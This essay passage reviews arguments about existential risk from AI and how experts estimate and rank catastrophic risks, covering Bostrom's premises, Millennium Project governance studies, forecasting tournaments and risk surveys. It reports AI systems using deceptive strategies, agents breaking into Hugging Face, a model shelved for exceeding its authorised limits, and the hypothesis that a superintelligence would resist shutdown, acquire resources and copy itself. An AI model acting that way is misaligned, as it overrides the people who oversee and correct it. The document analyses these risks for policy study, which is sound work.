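The argument for the first premise is that human intelligence comes from a physical brain, and no known law prevents a machine from doing better. The main objection is that current methods may not produce such a machine. In the Millennium Project's 2023 report, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, advised developers to abandon generative models as a route to autonomous AI. Russell thought that systems still lacked a real understanding of the world and the ability to plan over long periods. He explained that a program that plays the board game Go can look 50 or 60 moves ahead, but for a robot that sends a command to its motors every millisecond, the same number of steps covers only about a twentieth of a second. He expected that finding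 the missing ideas would take at least a decade, and making them work at scale perhaps another.

The case for Russell's doubt about planning has weakened since then. METR measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person would need to complete it. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) estimates that the length at which an early version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time is at least 16 hours, compared with about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. But the tasks are mostly software work with a clear test of success, so they provide less evidence about whether such systems understand the physical world, which is LeCun's concern. The first premise is still the easiest of the three to accept, if enough time is allowed.

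The second premise rests partly on what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, that a system of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal. Great intelligence would therefore not by itself make a machine kind. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that is asked to solve a mathematical problem and turns the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The machine acts without malice, pursuing a goal that leaves out other things its designers cared about.

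Critics reply that a machine clever enough to take over the world would understand that nobody wanted the result. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), argue that the case for existential risk from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. To outwit humanity, the machine needs general intelligence, which would include the ability to reflect on its goals. To keep pursuing an absurd goal, it needs only the narrower ability to find means to an end. The objection is serious, but a machine could fully understand what people want and still not act on it, as a fraudster does.

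Today's systems learn from human writing and feedback and usually follow instructions as they were meant, which makes the calculator story less likely than it seemed in 2002. However, they do not always do so. Glenn's slides list five models in which researchers documented deceptive strategies, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did something their developers had not intended. These cases support a mild form of the second premise, because they show unintended behaviour but not a lasting aim that conflicts with human survival.

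Bostrom bases the third premise on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals require some of the same means. A machine working on a proof, for example, cannot finish if somebody switches it off, and it can finish sooner with more computers. A machine may therefore resist correction and acquire resources whatever its goal is. Kasirzadeh explains that extra computing power could make such a system better at getting still more, with nothing inside the process to slow it down.

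People might be able to slow a superintelligence down from outside. It would need chips, electricity and repairs, and its developers would probably have met similar faults in weaker systems first. Rival companies and governments would have other powerful systems that might help to contain it. But it would be harder to switch off if hospitals and banks depended on it, or if it could copy itself to other computers. Bostrom only assumed that superior intelligence would give the machine enough power to annihilate people. That assumption needs defending, because intelligence does not automatically bring control of factories or armies.

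According to Glenn's slides, the head of Microsoft AI recommends shutting a system down when it can improve itself, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously, all without human involvement. This rule would be most useful if developers applied it before a system met all four conditions, since by then it might be too late.

If all three premises are possible, superintelligence is an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, which requires only that nobody can rule out the outcome. The size of the risk depends on probabilities that experts estimate very differently.

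### Decisive and accumulative risk

The argument so far concerns one decisive failure of one system. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this decisive risk and contrasts it with accumulative risk, which does not require superintelligence. In accumulative risk, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

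Her example is set in 2040. AI-written falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals have taken over household devices, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the world economy has split into rival blocs. Then a cyberattack that uses AI cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information refuse to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. In calmer times, engineers might have restored power and ended the crisis.

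Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risk, which is sudden like a wild card, from accumulative risk, which builds up slowly like a megacrisis. The wild card comparison is weaker because the public already knows and argues about warnings of a machine takeover, so a takeover is nearer to Markley's Type III than to a classic wild card. She also separates the two kinds by number of causes. Her accumulative scenario still needs a sudden trigger, so it fits the Cascade Institute's model of stress, trigger and crisis almost exactly.

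Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread quickly, but not that the damage would be permanent, and most economies recovered within a few years. Her scenario describes a global catastrophe, but the claim that nobody could recover from it needs more support. It is also unclear how much of the catastrophe should be attributed to AI, since trade wars and inequality contribute so much to it.

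The distinction matters most for policy. For decisive risk, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI, with international monitoring like that for nuclear weapons. A treaty on superintelligence would do little about accumulative risks such as citizens losing trust in what they read. For these, she recommends many bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

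### What The Millennium Project asked, and whom

The Millennium Project has concentrated on control of AGI. It began in 2023 by collecting views on 22 questions from 55 experts and leading figures from the United States, China, Britain, Canada, the European Union and Russia. The Millennium Project (2023) reports that it interviewed about 25 of them and "documented" another 30, in some cases by collecting statements they had already made online. The participants answered only the questions they chose, so the result is a collection of views rather than a survey.

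In a second phase, The Millennium Project asked a wider group, including diplomats, lawyers and futurists, what to do. It used a Real-Time Delphi, which has no fixed rounds, so people can revise their answers as often as they like before the deadline. According to the project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), 338 people from 65 countries signed in during the last weeks of 2023, and 229 answered at least one question. The project's later pages give 335 participants, apparently including people who only read the questions. Between 179 and 190 people rated the effectiveness of each of five global governance models.

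| Model | High or very high | Low or very low |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems that do the monitoring | 51% | 20% |
| A UN agency for AGI, with some tasks left to existing UN and trade bodies | 47% | 24% |
| Decentralised AGI that no one owns | 45% | 25% |
| The most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres | 42% | 36% |
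| A UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41% | 26% |

The ranking is weak evidence for any of these models. The first had only five more favourable ratings than the second, and the project recruited participants through its own network. Support was almost the same for the second model, which would create a single authority over AGI, and the third, which would prevent any single authority from controlling it. The clearest result is the opposition to pooling chips. Respondents objected that governments would not give up their own systems and that the centres would attract hackers.

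Respondents agreed more about switching machines off. When rating features of a licensing system, 70 per cent gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to the ability to turn off an AGI that broke its rules, both automatically and by human decision. One warned that attackers could use the switch too, and suggested turning off parts of the system instead. Only 29 per cent gave similar marks to software inside each AGI that would audit it continuously. The report nevertheless recommends that developers include such software.

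### From the studies to the United Nations

Glenn's book *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) brings the two phases together. It also discusses how a UN agency might work and how AGI would affect employment. In its press release, The Millennium Project says there is little time to set up controls before AGI either transforms civilisation or potentially ends it.

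By then the project had taken its case to the United Nations. *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* (Mindplex, 2024) covers an open letter with 230 signatories, which the project sent with the World Academy of Art and Science and the World Futures Studies Federation. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly later asked Glenn to form and chair an expert panel. The council consists of former Assembly presidents and can advise the Assembly but has no power over it. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) compares it to the British House of Lords.

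The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) summarises the conclusions of a panel whose members included Russell and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. The panel warned that AGI could emerge within the decade. It called for a special session of the General Assembly, a global observatory to track progress, a system to certify safe AGI, and work towards a convention and an international agency. It also warned that AGI could help attackers to build weapons of mass destruction or disable power grids.

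The panel's members lend its report authority, but the report does not independently confirm the project's findings, because Glenn chaired the panel and both Russell and Bengio were among the original 55. Some Delphi respondents had doubted that the United Nations could enforce such rules, given its record on nuclear proliferation and land mines. Compliance would also be harder to verify than with missiles, which inspectors can count, because a company could train an AGI in an ordinary-looking data centre.

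The United Nations has since made more progress on AI than on AGI. Its scientific panel published a first assessment in July 2026, and none of the seven subject areas listed in UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026) mentions AGI. In May, Glenn had quoted Bengio, the panel's co-chair, as regretting that it had no working group on AGI. Most members were more worried about present harms, inequality and the concentration of power, and some resisted discussing loss of control because it seemed hypothetical. Their priorities are closer to Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk.

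The Millennium Project (2026) released the combined 169-page study, *Future AI–AGI: Issues, Governance, Scenarios*, in August. It adds five scenarios of AGI governance up to 2035, ranging from failure to success. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* lists Ben Goertzel and Glenn among the scenarios' authors. Goertzel runs SingularityNET, the project's example of decentralised AGI, so he has a stake in one of the models. The 55 experts' views also appear to date from 2023, which is a long time ago in this field.

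### Where matters stand in late 2026

Forecasts for AGI now range from a few years to the middle of the century. In July 2026 the forecasting site Metaculus gave August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for the first general one. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), gives a median of 2050 for its experts and 2047 for forecasters with strong records, assuming AGI arrives this century. Part of the gap comes from the institute's demanding definition, which requires a system to outperform a professional in the top tenth of every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also thinks recent test results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

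These dates affect how useful the project's scenarios are. If AGI comes around 2030, the scenarios cover the first years in which governments would have to deal with it, but if it comes in 2050, they end fifteen years before it arrives.

The companies building AI have also begun to call for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the pace should be controlled and promised to match that commitment. Later that month, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*).

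Such statements deserve some caution, because a slowdown that rivals also observed could protect the companies now in the lead. But shelving a model costs money, so it is better evidence of concern than an essay. It also shows that developers can still find and hold back a system that oversteps its limits, at least when they test for it. The third premise of the argument concerns machines that developers could no longer find and hold back in this way.

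## Ranking risks by estimated probability

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 forecasters and specialists who disagreed about AI because of that disagreement. The worried participants put the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The higher estimate would place AI at the top of almost any ranking of risks, while the lower is close to the 0.1 per cent that Toby Ord gives for climate change.

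Nobody can settle such a disagreement by counting past cases, because humanity has never gone extinct, but researchers have still produced many estimates. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) collects 67 of them, covering 13 kinds of hazard, and compares ten methods of producing them. Some methods start from records of past events, and others from what people believe.

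### Working from the record

The simplest way to estimate the probability of an event is to count how often it has happened. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a calculation based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, which puts the chance of extinction from natural hazards below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. But early humans did not depend on power grids and container ships, so their survival is an imperfect guide to ours. Astronomers have tracked 95 per cent of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide, which gives them a better basis for estimating the risk than counting past strikes. They put the chance that an asteroid that size will hit the Earth in the next century at about 1 in 120,000.

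A short record can be misleading. If asteroids of some smaller size hit the Earth with a probability of 0.004 a year, the chance of seeing none in a century is 0.996^100, or 67 per cent, and someone with only that century of data would probably underestimate the danger. The risk analyst Gordon Woo recommends also counting near misses, since they too are evidence of how many asteroids there are.

Researchers sometimes estimate the probability of events larger than any on record by extrapolating from smaller ones. They may assume a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. Suppose attacks that kill 100 people happen once a year, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes them five times rarer. An attack that kills a million people would then happen about once in 625 years, and one that kills all eight billion about once in 330,000 years. If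 the factor is four instead of five, the last figure falls to about 57,000 years. Researchers might not be able to tell from data on small attacks which factor is right, and the same rule may not hold for attacks large enough to cause human extinction.

Another approach is to break an unprecedented event into steps that have happened before and multiply their probabilities. Several scientists used it to estimate the risk of a pandemic starting from research on modified flu viruses, multiplying the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that it then escapes. Beard and colleagues point out that two of the resulting estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million, although both used the same model.

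Engineers use fault trees when a failure could come about in several ways. The analyst starts with the failure and works backwards, joining causes with "and" if all of them are necessary and with "or" if any one is enough. Here is a small tree for nuclear war, with invented annual probabilities:

- A false alarm occurs (10 per cent) *and* officers believe it (1 per cent), which gives 0.1 per cent.
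- *Or* a political crisis occurs (2 per cent) *and* leaders let it grow into war (5 per cent), which also gives 0.1 per cent.

The total is about 0.2 per cent a year, or 1 in 500. The tree also shows where prevention would help, since better checks on alarms would shrink the first branch. But it treats the branches as separate, and officers are surely more likely to believe an alarm during a crisis. A Bayesian network can include that dependence. If the chance that they believe one rises to 20 per cent in a crisis year, the false-alarm branch grows from 0.1 to about 0.14 per cent, even though such years are rare. However, somebody has to supply a probability for every connection, and with little evidence those choices can determine the result. When Beard and colleagues wrote, nobody had used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly.

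Researchers can also adapt large models built for other purposes, such as models of flu outbreaks or the climate. Beard and colleagues rate this method highly when specialists use it. They are less keen on outsiders treating a model's extreme results as forecasts, because most of these models were never designed for catastrophes and an extreme result may come from a fault in the model.

### Working from judgement

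Of the sources Beard and colleagues collected, 45 per cent relied at least partly on opinion with no direct link to data or a model. These included every source on AI.

Some opinions about the probability of a risk are more careful than others. Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel reviewed methods for forming these estimates in 2013, and Beard and colleagues describe four of them. In a holistic assessment, a person considers everything they know and gives a probability. In the "whole evidence Bayesian" approach, they divide the risk into separate threats and estimate each one, so a critic can change the estimate for pandemics without changing the others.

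In evidential reasoning, the assessor judges what each piece of evidence contributes and can leave part of the question open. Humans' ability to adapt well to new environments, for example, might support a 30 per cent probability that we survive the next thousand years and a 10 per cent probability that we do not, with the other 60 per cent uncommitted. A formula then combines the pieces. In the last approach, which comes from futures work, the assessor writes extinction scenarios until few new ones come to mind, then judges what share of all possible futures they represent. This makes unfamiliar routes to disaster harder to overlook, though people who are good at inventing scenarios may give higher probabilities. In 2020 Beard and colleagues could find no good example of the last three methods in research on existential risk, although these methods require little more than writing down one's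 reasoning.

Some philosophers have tried to estimate the probability of human extinction without evidence about particular hazards. According to the "doomsday argument", we are unlikely to be living in the first 5 per cent of human history, just as a ticket drawn at random is unlikely to come from the first 5 per cent of the roll. A very long future would place us in that first 5 per cent, so the argument concludes that such a future is improbable. Different versions give very different estimates, and one gives a 20 per cent chance that we will not survive the next century. Beard and colleagues give the argument their lowest rating for rigour, but accept that it could supply a starting estimate to be corrected with evidence. However, there is so little evidence about extinction that it may not change the starting estimate much.

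Asking many people can cancel out individual errors, provided they do not all share the same ones. Even then, group averages can behave strangely. Imagine that three experts estimate the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence and the chance that it would then kill everyone:

| Expert | Superintelligence is built | It then kills everyone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 25% |
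| C | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Median | 50% | 50% | 9% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 25 per cent, but the median of the experts' own answers is 9 per cent. A report could quote either figure as the panel's view.

Expert panels do better when someone helps the experts reason through the question. David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease, none of whom wanted to be quoted, about a natural outbreak that kills a billion people. At first many of them rejected the idea. He asked for a fundamental reason why it could not happen, then had them work out what such a disease would have to be like. Most ended up with fairly similar views, and the one who still thought it impossible could now give a reason, which was that public health services would always stop the outbreak in time.

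Beard and colleagues find that no method is best for every purpose, and that each of the ten scores low on at least one of their four criteria: rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use and usefulness. They would like wider use of structured panels, such as Delphi studies, especially on AI. Tonn and Stiefel propose giving a panel the results of all the other methods before asking for its judgement. Beard and colleagues fear that this would blend different ways of thinking into one and hide useful disagreement.

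### Three rankings and what became of them

Three sets of estimates cover enough hazards to serve as rankings. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the oldest, which came from an informal questionnaire handed out at a conference in Oxford. Ord published his own estimates in his book *The Precipice* (2020). The third set comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants: experts on the various hazards, and "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate short-term predictions.

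| Ranking | Who answered | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, July 2008 | Participants in a conference on global catastrophic risk | Best guess at the chance of human extinction from each cause before 2100 (medians) | Superintelligent AI 5%; nanotechnology weapons 5%; all wars 4%; engineered pandemic 2%; nuclear war 1%; natural pandemic 0.05%; total 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Ord alone | Chance of an existential catastrophe from each cause in the next 100 years | Unaligned AI 1 in 10; engineered pandemics 1 in 30; climate change 1 in 1,000; nuclear war 1 in 1,000; total 1 in 6 |
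| Tournament experts, June to October 2022 | About half of 169 participants | Chance of human extinction by 2100 (medians) | AI 3%; nuclear war 0.55%; total 6% |
| Tournament superforecasters, June to October 2022 | The other half | The same | AI 0.38%; nuclear war 0.07%; total 1% |

AI comes first, or joint first, in every row. The totals are harder to compare. Ord's 1 in 6 (about 17 per cent) is close to the 19 per cent from the 2008 conference, but his figure also includes permanent collapse and permanent tyranny, which the conference participants were not asked about. He also worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom, so the two figures are not fully independent.

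Neither of the two older rankings includes cyberterrorism. The 2008 questionnaire also left out climate change, but when invited to name other risks, several participants added climate disasters and one suggested a high-tech attack on "brittle IT-based societies". Sandberg and Bostrom advised taking the results "with a grain of salt", partly because they had excluded blank answers, some of which may have meant zero.

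Ord wrote that each of his figures could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA (2020) considered this range surprisingly confident for such a subject and thought that errors of ten times or more were possible. MichaelA also noted that Ord puts "unforeseen" human-made risks at 1 in 30 and "other" ones, such as nanotechnology and dystopias, at 1 in 50. Ord's estimates therefore make these unforeseen risks about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, and it is difficult to imagine what evidence could support or refute that comparison.

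Ord (2024), in *The Precipice Revisited*, went back over his four main hazards. He gave no new numbers, because he had rounded the old ones heavily and thought none had moved far, but he did say which way they had gone:

- **Climate change: down.** Emissions are well below the worst pathway that scientists had considered. Scientists have also narrowed their likely range for the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which makes extreme heat less probable.
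- **Nuclear war: up.** Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last big arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that supplied about 45 per cent of the money for work on nuclear peace had withdrawn.
- **Pandemics: mixed.** Several COVID-19 vaccines were ready within a year, when the previous record was ten. But governments spent little on preparing for the next pandemic, and risky research on viruses continued.
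- **AI: mixed.** Language models learn a great deal about human values from what they read, and governments had begun to take notice. On the other side, the largest companies in the world were now racing one another.

In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The Precipice Revisited*, a reply that appears to be Ord's mentions the unusually long run of hot weather and suggests that "mixed" might be the better word for climate change too. One of his points about AI is also less reassuring now. He observed in 2024 that language models are not inherently agents, though he expected people to build agents out of them. Companies have since done so, and agents of this kind broke into Hugging Face.

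*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that participants went through four stages of discussion and earned rewards for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, the organisers hoped that combining experts' knowledge with superforecasters' skill would produce agreed figures. After four months, the experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was still six times the superforecasters'. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the median estimates were about 20 per cent among experts and 9 per cent among superforecasters.

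The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored forecasts on 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that have since been resolved, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both groups expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* adds that the superforecasters were further off. This is a reason to trust their low estimate of the risk from AI only slightly less, because forecasters can misjudge how fast AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it will not kill everyone.

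ÓhÉigeartaigh's 2025 review of existential risks ranks them mostly in words rather than numbers, with natural hazards at the bottom. He writes that nuclear war and environmental damage could be catastrophic, but that a direct route from either to extinction is hard to find. Technologies that do not exist yet may, in his view, be the greatest danger. For AI, he quotes a survey of 2,778 researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or something equally bad. He regards Ord's figures as partly guesswork and cites criticism that those for climate change and engineered pandemics are too high. A ranking in words does not show how much more likely one hazard is than another, but it avoids false precision.

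### How two hazards can change places

Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, a reply to Beard and colleagues, argues that the probability of a catastrophe depends on the severity being considered. The Oxford survey, which covered three levels of harm, shows how much this matters. The median estimate of the chance that wars would kill at least a million people before 2100 was 98 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for at least a billion and 4 per cent for everyone. For superintelligent AI, the estimates were 10, 5 and 5 per cent.

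Multiplying the deaths from each outcome by its median probability gives a rough estimate of expected deaths. The table uses the lowest number of deaths in each band, and today's population for extinction.

| Outcome | Deaths counted | All wars | Superintelligent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million to a billion deaths | 1 million | 68% × 1 million = 0.7 million | 5% × 1 million = 0.05 million |
| A billion or more, but not extinction | 1 billion | 26% × 1 billion = 260 million | 0 |
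| Extinction | 8 billion | 4% × 8 billion = 320 million | 5% × 8 billion = 400 million |
| Expected deaths | | About 581 million | About 400 million |

War ranks above AI by expected deaths but below it by probability of extinction. The difference in extinction probability is only one percentage point, from an informal survey, and subtracting one median from another treats the participants' answers as if one person had given them. But the order also reverses lower down the list, where the gap is much wider. The same arithmetic puts natural pandemics above nanotechnology accidents by expected deaths (54 million against 45 million), although participants thought the accidents ten times as likely to cause human extinction.

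The order of the hazards depends on how much weight extinction gets. A health minister who is responsible for people now alive has good reason to rank by expected deaths. Someone who also counts future generations would treat extinction as the loss of far more than eight billion lives, and AI overtakes war once that figure reaches about 26 billion. Two people could therefore agree on every probability in the survey and still reasonably disagree about which hazard should get the money.

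### How much action a number would justify

A government that has ranked the risks must still decide how much to do about the one at the top. For this decision, Tonn and Stiefel described six levels of action in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty* (*Futures*, 2014), from doing nothing (Level I) to an extreme war footing (Level VI), in which whole economies are organised around reducing the risk of extinction.

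The level also depends on the risk over the next thousand years, which they express as a lower and an upper probability because a single figure would hide how unsure people are. It depends too on what we owe to future generations, of which they consider three views: that we should act so as to have no regrets, that we should be fair to those who come later, and that we should keep their options open.

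Two estimates can have the same midpoint but different ranges, such as 4 to 6 per cent and almost zero to 10 per cent. Even the lower end of the narrow range is alarming, so the case for costly measures holds across the whole range. With the wide range, a government might prefer to fund research first, or choose measures it would want anyway, such as better hospitals. Someone who cares most about keeping options open may look mainly at the upper end, and so favour stronger action on the same evidence.

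The proposal is useful because it makes people say in advance what they would do if an estimated probability turned out to be high. Hardly anyone who quotes a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe recommends anything like Level VI, which suggests that they doubt either the estimate or that such drastic action would work. A war footing would also be dangerous. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes the worry that the threat of extinction could be used to justify pre-emptive attacks or authoritarian government.

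### False precision, and why people still use numbers

Many people think that none of these figures should influence policy. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues this about AI, and the spread of estimates supports the argument. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, presents a survey in which AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. The median of such estimates may depend more on whom the organisers invited than on the actual risk from AI.

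Ranking can itself introduce error. If every estimate is partly luck, the top-ranked hazard is likely to be one that people have overestimated, much as the winner of an auction has often paid too much. The effect is strongest for the hazards with the least evidence, because their estimates can be furthest off. AI is particularly exposed to this error because it leads all the rankings and has no track record against which to check the estimates, though the danger may still be real.

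The usual reply is that governments have to set priorities, and that setting them implies estimates of probability, even if nobody writes them down. The essay on AI agrees that governments have to set priorities, noting that they do not worry much about an alien invasion. Beard and colleagues make the same point to futurists who would rather map several futures than forecast one, because somebody still has to decide which research to fund and which risks to trade against each other. In 2006 the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used a probability of extinction to decide how much weight to give to people in the future. It assumed a 0.1 per cent chance each year, which comes to 9.5 per cent over a century. Leaving extinction out would have meant assuming a probability of zero.

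The reply is correct, but it justifies less precision than the rankings give. A minister who pays to halve one risk but won't spend the same amount to halve another that is equally deadly is acting as if the first were more likely. That choice implies an order of likelihood, and perhaps a rough ratio, but hardly a figure like 0.38 per cent.

Often the decision does not depend on the exact probability. If a life is worth a million dollars, a billion-dollar safety programme that cut the chance of extinction from AI by a tenth would pay for itself at any risk above about 1 in 800,000. The worried and the sceptical groups in the institute's study should therefore both support it. They would have far more reason to disagree about a proposal to stop developing advanced AI altogether, because the lost benefits could be enormous and the answer would depend on whether the risk was nearer 20 per cent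 or 0.12 per cent. The assumed reduction of a tenth may be the weakest number in the example, because nobody knows how much a given programme would reduce the risk, and researchers have spent far less effort on estimating that than on estimating the risk itself.

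## Ranking risks by expert survey

Most of the risk rankings that reach ministers and company boards come from surveys in which hundreds or thousands of people mark a list of dangers and the organisers add up the marks. These rankings do not include a probability of extinction. Several of the surveys appear every year or two, so newspapers can report which risks have gone up or down, but the surveys' rankings often differ.

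The World Academy of Art and Science's Risk Landscape Chart covers 37 reports and 11 books from the late 1970s to 2026. For most of them, it gives the method and about five leading risks, numbered if the work ranked them and bulleted otherwise. The compilers found that some threats appear often, including geopolitical instability, cyberattacks, climate change and AI. They found no agreed order, which they admit leaves readers "somewhat at a loss" about which risks are most urgent.

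The chart is a useful index but a poor way to follow changes over time, because its rows can use different survey questions. The row for the World Economic Forum's *The Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) lists the risks that respondents expected to do the most harm within two years, while the row for the previous edition lists those that respondents thought most likely to cause a crisis that year. Armed conflict therefore appears to have dropped from first place to fifth. On the question about the most likely crisis, which the Forum asked in both years, it dropped only from first to second.

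### Three surveys and three foresight exercises

The World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting in Davos, surveyed its own network in August and September 2025. It used 1,302 of the 1,564 responses, 38 per cent of them from business and 24 per cent from academia. Respondents scored 33 risks from 1 to 7 for their likely impact worldwide, first over two years and then over ten, and the Forum averaged the scores. Geoeconomic confrontation, in which countries use tariffs, sanctions and supply chains as weapons, ranked highest over two years, and extreme weather ranked highest over ten. Respondents also named the one risk they thought most likely to cause a global crisis in 2026.

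*Future Risks Report* (2025), by the French insurance company AXA, draws on a survey of 3,595 "experts" in 57 countries. Respondents did not need expertise in any particular risk, and 82 per cent worked for AXA. Each chose five risks from a list of 25 and ranked them by potential impact over the next five to ten years. A first choice earned five points, a second choice four, and so on. Climate change came first, followed by geopolitical instability, cybersecurity, AI and social tensions. The polling company Ipsos, which runs the survey, reports in *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026) that experts moved AI to first place and climate change to second, while the general public still ranked climate change first.

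The United Nations (2024) asked more than 1,100 people in 136 countries how likely and severe they thought each of 28 risks was, and combined the answers into an importance score. Failure to act on climate change ranked first, and did so again when the United Nations surveyed 1,300 people in 155 countries for the 2026 edition. According to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *대규모 전쟁 위험, 2년 새 ‘급등’…임박도 16계단 올라 5위* (2026), AI rose five places to 12th, while biological risks and new pandemics each fell eight places, to 19th and 20th.

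The other three are foresight exercises from 2024 that the World Academy summarises in its chart. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, used a Delphi survey of 92 experts to help map 40 risks. Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, described and ranked 35 "plausible disruptions". The Millennium Project's *State of the Future 20.0* draws on expert assessment and lists its main threats without ranking them.

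None of the three large surveys has an entry for cyberterrorism or superintelligence, so the table uses the closest entries. Numbers are ranks, and "listed" means the list is unranked. For the foresight exercises, the table covers only the leading entries in the World Academy's chart, so a hazard missing from a row may still appear in the full report.

| Exercise | Climate change | Pandemics | Cyberattacks | AI |
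|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Economic Forum, two years (33 risks) | Extreme weather 4; change to Earth systems 24 | 27 | 6 | 30 |
| World Economic Forum, ten years (33 risks) | Extreme weather 1; change to Earth systems 3 | 22 | 8 | 5 |
| AXA experts, 2025 (25 risks) | 1 | Below 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Ipsos for AXA, experts, 2026 (20 risks) | 2 | Below 10 | 4 | 1 |
| United Nations, 2024 (28 risks) | 1 | New pandemic 12; biological risks 11 | 14 | 17 |
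| United Nations, 2026 (28 risks) | 1 | New pandemic 20; biological risks 19 | On the form | 12 |
| Joint Research Centre (unranked) | Environmental degradation listed | Not shown | Not shown | AI surpassing human capabilities listed |
| Policy Horizons Canada (ranked) | Ecosystem collapse 2 | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| *State of the Future 20.0* (unranked) | Listed | Synthetic biology listed | Only information warfare listed | Unregulated advanced AI listed |

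Climate change is at or near the top of every large survey, at least in the form of extreme weather. Pandemics never reach the top ten. AI's rank varies the most, from first to 30th, and both of those rankings come from surveys published in 2026.

### Likelihood, severity and readiness

In the same survey, the World Economic Forum's respondents ranked AI 30th for severity over two years but eighth among the risks most likely to cause a crisis in 2026. The Forum suggests that they saw the danger as still distant, or as part of other risks such as disinformation and war. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with AI's eighth place for 2026. But only 4 per cent of respondents, about 50 people, chose AI on that question, so a worried minority could have put it eighth while most respondents gave it a low score for severity.

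The severity question is also ambiguous. "Likely impact" could mean how bad a pandemic would be if it happened, or how much harm to expect given its probability, and the average mixes scores based on both readings. A respondent using the first reading might give pandemics a 7 over both two and ten years, while a respondent using the second should give them a higher score over ten years because there is more time for a pandemic to start.

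The United Nations avoids this problem by asking about likelihood and severity separately, but journalists can still confuse importance with timing. The headline of allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026) contradicts the survey's main ranking, in which large-scale war came fourth. War had risen 16 places in a separate ranking of how soon people expected each risk, but only to fifth.

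The order of the four hazards nearly reverses when respondents rate preparedness. In 2024 the United Nations also asked respondents how well prepared international institutions were for each risk. Climate change scored 4.8, the highest of all 28 risks, compared with 4.2 for a new pandemic, 4.1 for AI and 3.9 for a cybersecurity breakdown. A government that started with the largest gap in preparation would therefore address cyberattacks first and climate change last. AXA's experts had a much lower opinion of the authorities, perhaps because the question was not limited to international bodies. Only 12 per cent of those who chose climate change as a top risk thought public authorities were well prepared for it.

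### Two years or ten

Some risks move by more than twenty places depending on the time horizon. In the Forum's survey, AI rises from 30th over two years to fifth over ten, and biodiversity loss rises from 26th to second. Geoeconomic confrontation falls from first to 19th, and it was the only risk that respondents expected to become less severe.

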